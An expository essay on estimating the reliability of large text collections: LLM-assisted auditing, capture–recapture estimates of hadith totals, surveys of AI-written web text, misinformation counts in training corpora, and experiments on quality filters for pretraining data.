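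In November 2026, Gao, Hu and colleagues went further in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* by also using the judges to decide which items people should check. Several cheap AI judges score each item as it arrives. A statistical model trained on the earlier human labels predicts how a person would label the item and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Items with more uncertain predictions are more likely to go to a person, as in Neyman allocation.

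Every item has some chance of being checked by a person. When a person checks an item, the method weights its label by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 10% chance counts ten times. The method therefore doesn't need accurate judges. If they are wrong about a whole class of items, a person will still check some of those items by chance, and those labels will represent the rest. Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations by making the judges biased, by making them share most of their errors, and by reversing part of the information they used on about 8% of items. Poor judges only make the method's ranges wider, and in these simulations the ranges still contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

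One of their tests with real data estimated how many headlines in a collection contained misinformation. People had already labelled every headline, so the true share, 55%, was known. To get a range ten points wide, the new method needed an average of 616 human labels, 17% fewer than the 742 needed by the best alternative. On a collection of news articles labelled for political leaning, it needed about 15% fewer labels to get a range of the same width.

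A plain random sample of a size fixed in advance would need only about 380 labels for a ten-point range at 55%. The method and its alternatives need more because they let the auditor monitor the range as labels come in and stop once it is narrow enough, which would invalidate an ordinary margin of error. An auditor who can fix the sample size beforehand may not want to collect the extra labels, but can still benefit from using the judges. In a simulation with about 2,000 labels and a fixed end point, Gao and colleagues got a range 3.4 points wide, compared with about 4.4 for a plain random sample of the same size.

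In the simulations, sending people the items on which the AI judges disagreed worked much worse than sending them items chosen at random. The judges can all make the same mistake, and they can also disagree about an item that any person would find easy. The method also assumes that human labels are correct. That is reasonable when the question is which of two answers a person prefers, but less reasonable when it is whether a web page is true, since human fact-checkers make mistakes too.

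### Estimating a total from two overlapping selections

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of a population they can't count directly. Suppose they catch 200 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish, which would put the total at about 1,000. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals caught both times.

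Al-Bukhari's and Muslim's books can serve as two samples of the sound reports in circulation. Without repeats, al-Bukhari's has 2,602 reports by Ibn Hajar's count, and Muslim's has 3,033 by Abd al-Baqi's. Abd al-Baqi's *Pearls and Corals Agreed Upon by the Two Sheikhs* collects the reports that appear in both. His introduction gives the total as 2,006, but the numbering in an online copy, *Lu'lu' wal-Marjan*, reaches only 1,906 in the last chapter, so the introduction probably contains a slip.

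Muslim's collection includes 1,906 of al-Bukhari's reports, or 73%. If it also includes 73% of all sound reports, its 3,033 reports imply a total of about 4,100. This total is an original calculation from published counts, not a figure from hadith scholarship.

The estimate is sensitive to those counts. Abd al-Baqi followed Ibn Hajar in treating a report as shared if al-Bukhari and Muslim both had it from the same Companion, even if the wording differed. Al-Bukhari gives the saying about deeds and intentions in seven places, and Muslim's wording matches only one of them. A stricter rule would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. Older totals for the two books have a larger effect. *Tayseer Mustalah Al-Hadith* gives each about 4,000 reports without repeats, although *Sharh Ikhtisar Culum Hadith*, a modern commentary, notes that scholars had repeated that number for al-Bukhari without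 counting until Ibn Hajar did so.

| Al-Bukhari | Muslim | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,602 | 3,033 | 1,906 | 4,141 |
| 2,602 | 3,033 | 2,006 | 3,934 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,906 | 8,395 |

The method also assumes that the two catches are independent, but al-Bukhari's and Muslim's were not. Muslim was al-Bukhari's student, heard reports from many of the same teachers and used similar tests. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, which makes the estimated total too small. Suppose critics would have accepted 10,000 reports, but only 4,141 were well known in the places where the two men studied. If each man had chosen independently from those 4,141, their books would overlap as much as they do now, and the estimate would miss the other 5,859.

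Some evidence points to such a shortfall. The two books together contain 3,729 different reports, so the estimate implies that the two men missed only about 400 between them. *Tayseer Mustalah Al-Hadith* rejects the critic Ibn al-Akhram's view that little had escaped them. Al-Hakim's *Mustadrak* alone may contain far more than 400 qualifying reports, unless most of them are new chains for texts already in the two books.

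The figure of 4,100 estimates how many reports critics of this kind would accept, not how many are true. Even if the two critics worked independently, both could accept a report that was invented early and later passed on by excellent transmitters. Similarly, the overlap between two quality filters would help estimate how many web pages such filters would pass, including any well-written falsehoods that both let through.

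Early critics reportedly gave their own totals for authentic reports. In IslamWeb's *Total number of authentic ahaadeeth* (2017), a questioner cites Ibn Hajar for a figure of about 4,400 from al-Qattan, Ibn Mahdi, Ibn Hanbal and others. This may be the same tradition that Azmi gives as 4,000. A modern collection of sound reports, catalogued as *Sahih al-Bukhari* (2017), also quotes the 4,400 from Ibn Hajar and specifies that it excludes repeats. It adds that Ishaq ibn Rahwayh, al-Bukhari's teacher, put the number at just over 7,000. The modern compiler selected 4,629.

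The 4,400 is close to 4,100. Al-Qattan and Ibn Mahdi died when al-Bukhari was a small child, so if they gave this figure, they can't have got it from his book. But Ibn Hajar wrote six centuries after them, no list of the 4,400 survives, and Ishaq's total is about 70% higher than the capture–recapture estimate. If the figures are genuine, critics before al-Bukhari probably already recognised several thousand distinct reports as sound. Those critics used much the same tests as he and Muslim did, so the agreement isn't evidence that the tests were right.

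## What samples of the web have found

### Pages, sites, words and claims

Researchers sampling the web must first decide whether to count pages, whole sites, words or single claims, and each unit gives a different result. Hadith scholars had the same difficulty, because they could count either chains of transmission or texts.

Duplication alone can double the share of documents that are false. In the raw text behind the CuraWeb corpus, the average document appeared about four and a half times. Suppose that 10% of the distinct documents were false, and that each false one appeared ten times and each true one four times. Then 22% of the documents a crawler collects would be false, compared with 10% after deduplication.

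A few large sites can also dominate a count of pages. In the survey by Visokay and colleagues, about 1% of domains (registered names such as wikipedia.org) held 29% of the pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) studies whole websites rather than individual pages, focusing on sites that consist mainly of machine-written text.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or pages, and both figures can be accurate. If 2% of claims were false, and every page made forty claims with the errors scattered at random, 55% of pages would contain at least one false claim.

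### How much of the web contains AI text

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 505,974 domains, using 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, which scores a domain by the number and importance of the other domains that link to it, and divided the ranking into six tiers. The top tier has about 900 domains, including the sites of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two lowest tiers include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The survey covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes 42% of Common Crawl's captures.

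Visokay and colleagues looked for AI text with two detectors: Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. They estimated the false alarm rate by running both detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web had so little AI text that nearly every flag was a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the pages in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. They estimated how much it missed by testing it on collections of text known to come from AI. It caught about 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts but only 36% of the texts in other languages. They then corrected the results for each kind of page, using a more elaborate method related to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

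An estimated 23.6% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose steadily from 11.6% in the most central tier to 27.5% in the least central. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, and about 30% on .com domains compared with 6% on .edu and .gov. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The two least central tiers account for 79% of the growth since late 2021, only somewhat more than their 71% share of pages.

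Their published figures also allow rough estimates in other units.

| What counts as one item | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A page | 24% |
| A page, weighted by PageRank | 16–21% |
| A domain, whatever its size | About 27% |
| A word on any page with AI text | About 28% |

Only the first row is Visokay and colleagues' own estimate. The second is roughly what someone following links at random would encounter, and it is lower because the top tier has 30% of total PageRank but only 4% of pages. The third assumes that large and small domains in the same tier are alike. The fourth assumes that short pages average 100 words, medium ones 225 and long ones 800. It is higher than the first because AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones.

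The 95% interval for the 23.6% estimate is 22.9% to 24.4%, which is probably too narrow. It assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once after 2021 and then stayed the same. If they never changed, the estimate rises to 27.7%. When Visokay and colleagues let the false-alarm rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the final figure fell to between 9% and 22%.

The two detectors also disagree. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it caught 34% to 73% of the AI text in the test collections. The statistical model accounts for this gap with the assumption that Binoculars misses most AI text on real web pages, so the estimate depends largely on Open Pangram. About a quarter is a reasonable central figure, but it could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

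None of this measures whether pages are accurate. An accurate price list counts as AI-edited text if a plumber asked a chatbot to tidy it up, and a claim that vaccines contain microchips counts as human writing if someone typed it out. A detector gives evidence about who or what wrote the words, which is one link in a page's chain of transmission. To estimate the share of false pages from that, researchers would need to know how often AI pages and human pages are wrong, and Visokay and colleagues didn't check either.

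### Why other surveys give different figures

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and aimed to sample 10,000 addresses for each month from August 2022 to May 2025.

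The gap between their 35% and the 24% is larger than it looks, because the 24% is for a later date and includes other languages. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that only about 16% of English pages contained AI text in January 2025. The gap is probably mostly because Dolezal and colleagues looked only at newly archived pages, while a Common Crawl snapshot includes many that people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

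The way they selected pages also raised the figure. They took at most one page from each site, so the rabbit breeder's site counted as much as Wikipedia, and AI text is more common on little-known sites. They judged each page by its longest paragraph and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words, which removed many of the short pages where AI text is rarer.

They did not correct for detector error. They used a commercial version of Pangram, which made no mistakes on test texts of more than 50 words, but they tested it on only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts in each length band. By the 3/*n* rule, a perfect score on 20 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%.

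Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. Together, these figures would imply that about 29% of the web's English pages were newer than ChatGPT, if no older page contained AI text and dated pages were typical of the rest. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot have a publication date in their code, and pages with dates, such as news articles, may not be typical.

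| Survey | Items counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any length | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
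| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page from each | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | Nearly half |

Visokay and colleagues' 33% and Pew's 10% are hard to reconcile, since both surveys used Open Pangram on English pages only a month apart. Pew included short pages and fed the detector all the text on a page, while Visokay and colleagues used only the main text. They estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of pages under Pew's conditions, and write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%. Pew also seems to have used a stricter cut-off. It flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other survey flagged 4.5% of such pages in English. A stricter cut-off raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI text, and Pew didn't correct for what it missed.

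Graphite, a marketing firm, reported the highest share. According to Visokay and colleagues, it found that nearly half of English articles were mainly AI-generated, and that the share had barely changed since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles, not shops, forums or other kinds of page.

### A small check for truth

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become less accurate as AI text spread. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to pick out up to five checkable claims from a page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people recruited online then looked for evidence in established sources, including news organisations, governments and universities. They marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence.

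Each month's error rate was the share of its claims that the checkers refuted. If AI text made the web less accurate, months with more AI text should have had higher error rates. Dolezal and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.19), which could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.27).

The paper plots monthly error rates but doesn't state an overall rate or the number of claims checked. Each person had five articles, so the total was at most 1,250 judgements, or about 38 a month. Some were second opinions, because the checkers' assignments overlapped by a fifth.

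That is far too few to find a modest difference. Suppose 5% of claims on human pages and 10% of claims on AI pages were false. As AI pages grew from nothing to 35% of the sample, the overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 6.75%. Chance would typically move each month's figure by nearly four points, so a study of this size would have about a one in ten chance of detecting the trend. The null result is very weak evidence that AI pages are as accurate as human ones. Comparing AI pages directly with human pages from the same month would have been a better test.

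The check also covered only claims that someone could refute. In The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, Dolezal says that AI may be quietly adding claims that nobody can check. A vague promise that a supplement "supports wellness" would not have counted as an error, and GPT-4o-mini might never have selected it.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages resembled one another more than human pages did, by 33% on their measure. Agreement between AI pages is therefore weaker evidence for a claim, because ten pages that repeat it may all have got it from the same model, like hadith transmitters who copied from one another.

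### Disputed medical claims in three training corpora

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three public training corpora (Dolma, C4 and RedPajama) for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism.

For each claim, they searched for documents that contained both of its keywords. Many of these mentioned the two words in unrelated places, so they kept only up to 100 documents in which the words appeared within 200 characters of each other. They then used GPT-4o to classify each of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither, and scaled the result up to the whole corpus.

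Suppose a million documents contain both words, and the researchers look at 400 of them to find 100 where the words are close together. GPT-4o classifies 20 of the 100 as supporting the claim, 45 as opposing it and 35 as neither. Of the 65 documents that take a side, 20 support the claim, or 31%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 20% of 25% of a million, or 50,000.

These are some of the real results for Dolma, which has 2.3 trillion tokens.

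| Claim | Support among documents taking a side | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

For vaccines and autism, the share was 44% in C4 and 25% in RedPajama. Across all the claims, most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few from peer-reviewed research.

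The choice of denominator matters a great deal. The 46,000 documents would make up only 0.002% of Dolma if they averaged 1,000 tokens each, but for a model learning about vaccines and autism, nearly a third of the documents that take a position would be wrong.

Jia and colleagues found signs that this affects models' answers. They asked four general-purpose models two kinds of question. When they asked whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers denied it and 10% supported it. When they asked a question that assumed the claim was true, such as how vaccines cause autism, denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. Three of the four models had public training corpora, and none of those three gave answers denying the claims about fluoride and magnets, which had the highest shares of support.

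For two of the models, false answers correlated more closely with the share of documents supporting the false claim than with the number of them. This suggests that a false claim does less harm if the corpus also contains many documents that refute it. But the correlation is based on only 12 claims, which differ in other ways. For example, people have argued publicly about vaccines and autism for decades, so developers may have trained their models to be especially careful with that question.

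Keyword sampling can also miss relevant documents. A page that blames "the jab" for a child's condition may contain neither keyword, and a long article can discuss both subjects without putting the two words close together. The samples are small, too. The margin of error on the 31% would be about nine percentage points if all 100 documents took a side, and it is larger because many did not. Jia and colleagues noticed that many of the neutral documents were low-quality pages that largely duplicated one another. If the supporting documents were similarly repetitive, the 46,000 might contain far fewer distinct texts. GPT-4o's mistakes also affect the estimates.

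The results are weak evidence about the rest of Dolma, because Jia and colleagues chose the claims for being disputed. For comparison, they tested a true claim, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective. Of the Dolma documents that took a side, 17% opposed this claim.

### Checking a whole corpus

None of these studies estimates what share of the claims in an entire training corpus is false. Dolezal and colleagues' fact-check comes closest, because it started from a random sample of pages rather than a list of known falsehoods.

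A larger version would be feasible. The checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on up to 25 claims. At that pace, checking 5,000 claims from 1,000 random documents would take about 140 hours, though difficult claims would take longer. Deciding how to score the results would be harder than checking the claims.

The auditors would first need to decide whether to count documents that make no factual claims. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 documents are stories, prayers and statements of taste, and 60 of the others contain a false claim. The share of faulty documents is 6% if the auditors count the 400 and 10% if they don't. Software that extracts claims could also mistake a line in a novel for a statement of fact.

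Some claims were true when written but are false now, as may be the case for a 2015 page that names the country's prime minister. An auditor measuring how careful web authors are should judge the page by what was true on its date, but most pages don't have a date in their code. If the aim is to find out what a model will learn, the auditor may prefer to count the page as wrong, because the model could repeat the old name as if it were current.

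Experts also disagree about whether some claims are true. Many web pages quote the Prophet as saying that deeds depend on intentions. Al-Bukhari accepted that attribution, but Juynboll's theory casts doubt on it, so an auditor who marks the claim as true or false takes a side. Marking it as conflicting evidence is fairer, but someone must then decide whether to include such claims in the share that is false.

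Many other claims concern things that nobody has recorded, such as a dog walker's ten years of experience. If checkers supported 60% of the claims, refuted 5% and couldn't settle the other 35%, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, and a larger sample would not narrow that range. Even the 60% would depend on the sources the checkers trusted. If news sites and official pages all repeated the same mistake, the checkers would mark it as supported.

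## Experiments on filtering training data

Developers rarely check whether a document's claims are true before they train a model on it. Most run it through a quality filter, and they judge the filter by how well the trained model does on standard tests.

### How a quality filter works

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a filter that several later projects have used. They gathered about 200,000 examples of text they wanted more of, which they called reference text. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and the rest from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They then drew about 200,000 documents at random from web text that had already passed some basic checks, and trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words and pairs of neighbouring words. They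 used the classifier to score the remaining web documents and kept the top 10%. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the score as measuring "resemblance" to the reference text.

Resemblance is only half of it. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each group, the score is:

score = *r* ÷ (*r* + *w*)

Here *r* is that kind of document's share of the reference text, and *w* is its share of ordinary web text. Suppose recipes make up 10% of both, while explanations of science make up 4% of the reference text and 1% of the web. Recipes score 0.5 and the explanations score 0.8, although the reference text contains more recipes. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, conclude that such filters favour documents close to the reference text and far from the ordinary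 crawl.

A document can pass the filter without closely resembling the reference text. *FLUX* (2026) gives the cut-off score in DataComp-LM as about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the formula held exactly, a document with that score would be of a kind 54 times as common on the ordinary web as in the reference text. It passes because about 90% of the other documents score lower.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on increasingly strict selections of data. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But for most kinds of reference text, the models eventually got worse at predicting that text, which should not have happened if the filter were simply finding more text like it. The researchers think the benefit comes mainly from removing bad documents.

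"Bad" here has little to do with whether a text is false. An explanation that attributes tides to the wind would score almost the same as one that attributes them to the Moon, because only a few words differ. An accurate table of tide times would probably score well below both. *Dolma* (2024), which describes one of the open corpora that Jia and colleagues searched for medical claims, says in a footnote that the term "quality filter" doesn't properly describe what filtering does.

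Some developers get their examples from a language model instead. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 to grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a smaller model to imitate the grades, ran it on their whole FineWeb corpus, and kept pages that scored at least 3. They told Llama 3 to focus on what children learn in primary and middle school so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. Even a highly accurate research paper could therefore get a lower grade than a worksheet.

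### A classifier trained on hadith reports

Researchers have trained a similar classifier on hadith. In *Pretrained Models Against Traditional Machine Learning for Detecting Fake Hadith* (2025), computer scientists in Saudi Arabia and Australia used 7,008 reports from al-Bukhari's *Sahih* as genuine examples and 1,536 reports from a website's list of fakes. Their best model, AraBERT, reached an F1 score of 99.94%. (F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right.)

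This is less impressive than it sounds, because the genuine and fake reports came from different websites and differed in more than authenticity. Every genuine report had a chain of transmitters. Apparently few of the fakes did, since the researchers removed chains only from the genuine reports when they repeated the test without chains. A classifier could therefore have done very well by checking whether a text began with a list of names. Without the chains, AraBERT's score fell to 98.23%, and that of a simpler method, logistic regression, fell from 99.35% to 93.53%.

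The study presents the fall as support for the traditional emphasis on chains. But hadith critics judged whether a chain was good, and this test can't show whether the classifier did the same or only checked that a chain was present. In the Baghdad story, all hundred reports had wrong chains, so a classifier that had learned only to look for a chain would have accepted every report.

The labels also limit what the classifier can find. The researchers counted everything in the *Sahih* as genuine, so if the classifier had flagged a report in it that al-Daraqutni criticised, they would have counted that as an error. They also defined "fake" to include weak reports, although hadith critics distinguished these from fabricated ones.

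Genuine reports make up 82% of this dataset, whereas al-Bukhari accepted 1.2% of his 600,000. This difference affects how reliable the classifier would be on a larger collection. If it misjudged 2% of each group, only about 0.4% of the reports it accepted from this dataset would be fake. From a collection of 600,000 reports of which 10% were sound, it would accept 58,800 sound reports and 10,800 unsound ones, so about 16% of its selection would be unsound.

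Haque and Islam (2026), in *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, find the same problems across the field. Researchers rely heavily on the canonical collections, and they seldom test whether a method works on other books or ask hadith experts to check the results. Sanadset 650K, a dataset that Haque and Islam also describe, may allow a better test because it draws on 926 books.

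### How much open corpora keep

Li, Fang and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens, taken from all of Common Crawl before 2023, and kept 3.8 trillion. That is 1.6%, close to al-Bukhari's 1.2%. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, estimate that removing near-copies from the 3.8 trillion tokens leaves only about 1 trillion, or 0.4% of the original 240 trillion. Al-Bukhari's 2,602 distinct texts are also 0.4% of his 600,000 reports. The match is a coincidence, and both 0.4% figures compare a count without repeats to a total that includes them.

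Other projects report keeping much larger shares, mostly because they start counting later in the filtering process. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduces the Dolma 3 corpus, for which language and rule-based filters reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion before any further selection.

| Corpus | Kept | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM | 3.8 trillion tokens | 240 trillion tokens of raw text in all languages | 1.6% |
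| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens of English, already filtered by rules and deduplicated | 8.7% |
| Nemotron-CC, top tier | 0.55 trillion tokens | 4.4 trillion tokens of distinct English text | 12.6% |
| Dolma 3, after the first filters | 38.7 billion documents | 252.6 billion documents | 15% |

Language filtering explains much of the 1.6% figure. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied DataComp-LM's steps to a random sample of the same crawl. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens. It would therefore have removed nearly three-quarters of the text because it did not classify that text as English, and it would have removed a Japanese encyclopedia article for the same reason.

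Li, Fang and colleagues used test scores to choose the final cut-off. They trained the same 6.9-billion-parameter model separately on 138 billion tokens from each of several selections of the data. Their Core score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

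| Reference text | Share kept by the classifier | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |

They chose the first row. Wikipedia would have been a more natural reference text than Reddit posts if they had cared most about factual accuracy, but it gave a lower score. They could also have justified a looser cut-off, because on their full set of 53 tests the 15% selection scored 21.5 and the 10% selection 21.4. Choosing by that score would have kept 50% more documents.

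Later developers have changed the cut-off for the same reason. *FLUX* combines DataComp-LM's filter with another and raises DataComp-LM's cut-off from 0.018 to 0.025, because the combination then does better on tests. A document that scores 0.02 would pass under the original cut-off but not the new one.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) deliberately ranks web documents by how closely they resemble example test questions. Filters can favour such documents even when nobody designs them to. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that DataComp-LM's filter placed every sample it was given from MMLU, and from a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%. Models trained on filtered corpora may therefore score well because the corpora contain the test questions. Li, Fang and colleagues checked this by removing passages that matched MMLU questions and retraining.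 The score did not fall (51.8% before, 52.7% after), so leaked questions probably don't explain the gains on that test.

Human judgement was a poor guide to these scores. Li, Fang and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to label 499 documents as good or bad for training, with three people judging each one. All three agreed on only 281. Given one document that most annotators called good and one that most called bad, a filter that put the question directly to a language model ranked the good one higher about 82% of the time. The classifiers based on word pairs did so about 73% of the time, yet models trained on data selected by the best of them had Core scores above 31, compared with 28.5 for the language-model filter.

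Even the human labelers were asked whether a document would be useful, not whether it was true. Their instructions gave a noodle recipe as a good example and a page of telephone numbers for a prayer line as a bad one, though the numbers may all have been correct.

### Comparing filtered and unfiltered text

Researchers test whether filtering helps by training identical models on different selections of text and comparing their scores. The main results up to 2024 strongly favoured filtering.

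| Experiment | Model size and training text | Looser selection | Stricter selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Fang and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters, 28.8 billion tokens | Core 27.5 | Core 30.2 |
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | MMLU 33%, ARC 46% | MMLU 37%, ARC 57% |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | MMLU 53.0% | MMLU 59.0% |

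ARC is a set of school science questions. None of the three experiments tested raw web text, because even the looser selection in each had already been filtered by language and deduplicated. The gain in the third experiment may have another cause, since nearly half of its stricter selection was questions and answers that a language model had written from web pages.

Su and colleagues were concerned that strict filtering leaves too little distinct text for large training runs. Developers were training models on 15 trillion tokens, but DataComp-LM had only about 1 trillion distinct ones, so training would repeat the same text many times. Earlier research had found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. A model trained on Su and colleagues' full corpus, which kept text from every quality tier, scored about the same on MMLU as one trained on DataComp-LM (53.0%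 against 53.4%), and the corpus had four times as much distinct text.

Experiments since then mostly show that filtering still helps when computing power is limited. The filter in *TBDFiltering* (2026) beat random selection on eight common tests, using Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) describes continued training of existing models on Portuguese text. One model did better in every category of task after 20 billion tokens of educational text than after 100 billion unfiltered tokens. But in another comparison, the filtered text did slightly better with equal training and slightly worse when the unfiltered text had its full 100 billion tokens.

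The best share of text to keep seems to grow with computing power. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that it rose from the top 3% to the top 10%, and to the top 30% on a second collection.

Mohri and colleagues studied filtering when computing power is ample and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest used the whole DataComp-LM procedure and left 2.1% of the tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, making repeated passes through the text, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner collections.

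The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw sample than on any of the four looser filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can learn from bad text without disrupting what it learns from good text, and that a small model lacks the capacity to do this.

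Larger raw samples needed more passes to beat their filtered versions. With a billion-parameter model, the raw text beat a moderately filtered version after about one pass when the sample had 670 million tokens, three passes when it had 2 billion, and ten when it had 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that all 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered, would beat a version filtered the same way at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

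The projection is very uncertain, because four passes over 240 trillion tokens with that much computing power would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters, some 25,000 times the size of the largest one trained in the experiments. The small-scale result is more secure. A model with enough capacity learned something from the discarded 98% that it could not learn from the filtered text, which undermines the idea that the discarded text is worthless.

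Developers have already become less strict about filtering. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a model trained on the top three of the five quality tiers that Su and colleagues defined. Those tiers held about 70% of the distinct English text in 2024.

### What filters remove by mistake

Early audits found that filters removed some people's writing more than others'. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, whose makers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. The rule removed text in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English far more often than text in white-aligned English. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban areas tended to score higher. Gururangan's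 team also found that the filter's scores did not match the factual reliability of news sources, which is direct evidence that this kind of filter doesn't select for truth.

Penedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in FineWeb-Edu. They compared how well models trained on it and models trained on the full FineWeb corpus predicted text from different sources. The educational filter improved prediction of Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worsened it for tweets in African American English, general Reddit posts, and the extremist forums Gab and 4chan. Many developers would be happy to exclude Gab and 4chan, but the filter did not separate dialect from abuse because neither closely resembles educational material.

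Filtering also changed the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, law, entertainment, travel and property. A model trained on it would therefore see relatively little text about practical subjects such as tenancy agreements.

DataComp-LM's filter may underrate journalism. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the filter and looked at documents with surprising scores. The random web documents used as bad examples included many well-written news articles, while the good examples were mostly questions and answers. The classifier may therefore have learned to treat the news format as a sign of low quality, which would lead it to score reliable reporting below confident answers from strangers on Reddit.

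Simple rules also make mistakes, as the one that caught mathematics in CuraWeb did. When Su and colleagues ran a standard set of rules on text from 13 Common Crawl snapshots, the rules removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality. They stopped applying the rules to documents that a classifier had rated highly. Trusting the classifier over the rules is sensible only if the classifier is usually right.

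### Uses for discarded text

Deduplication sometimes removes better text than it keeps. Penedo and colleagues started with the newest Common Crawl snapshot and worked backwards, deleting anything from an older snapshot that resembled a page they had already kept. This removed about 460 billion tokens from a 2013 snapshot and left about 31 billion. They then deduplicated the removed text on its own, and a model trained on it did better than one trained on the text they had kept from that snapshot.

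Samples of the surviving text had more advertisements and lists of keywords. A useful page tends to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so deleting repeats from the old snapshot removed many of its best pages. Al-Hakim had a similar difficulty with the *Mustadrak* because al-Bukhari and Muslim had already taken many of the best reports.

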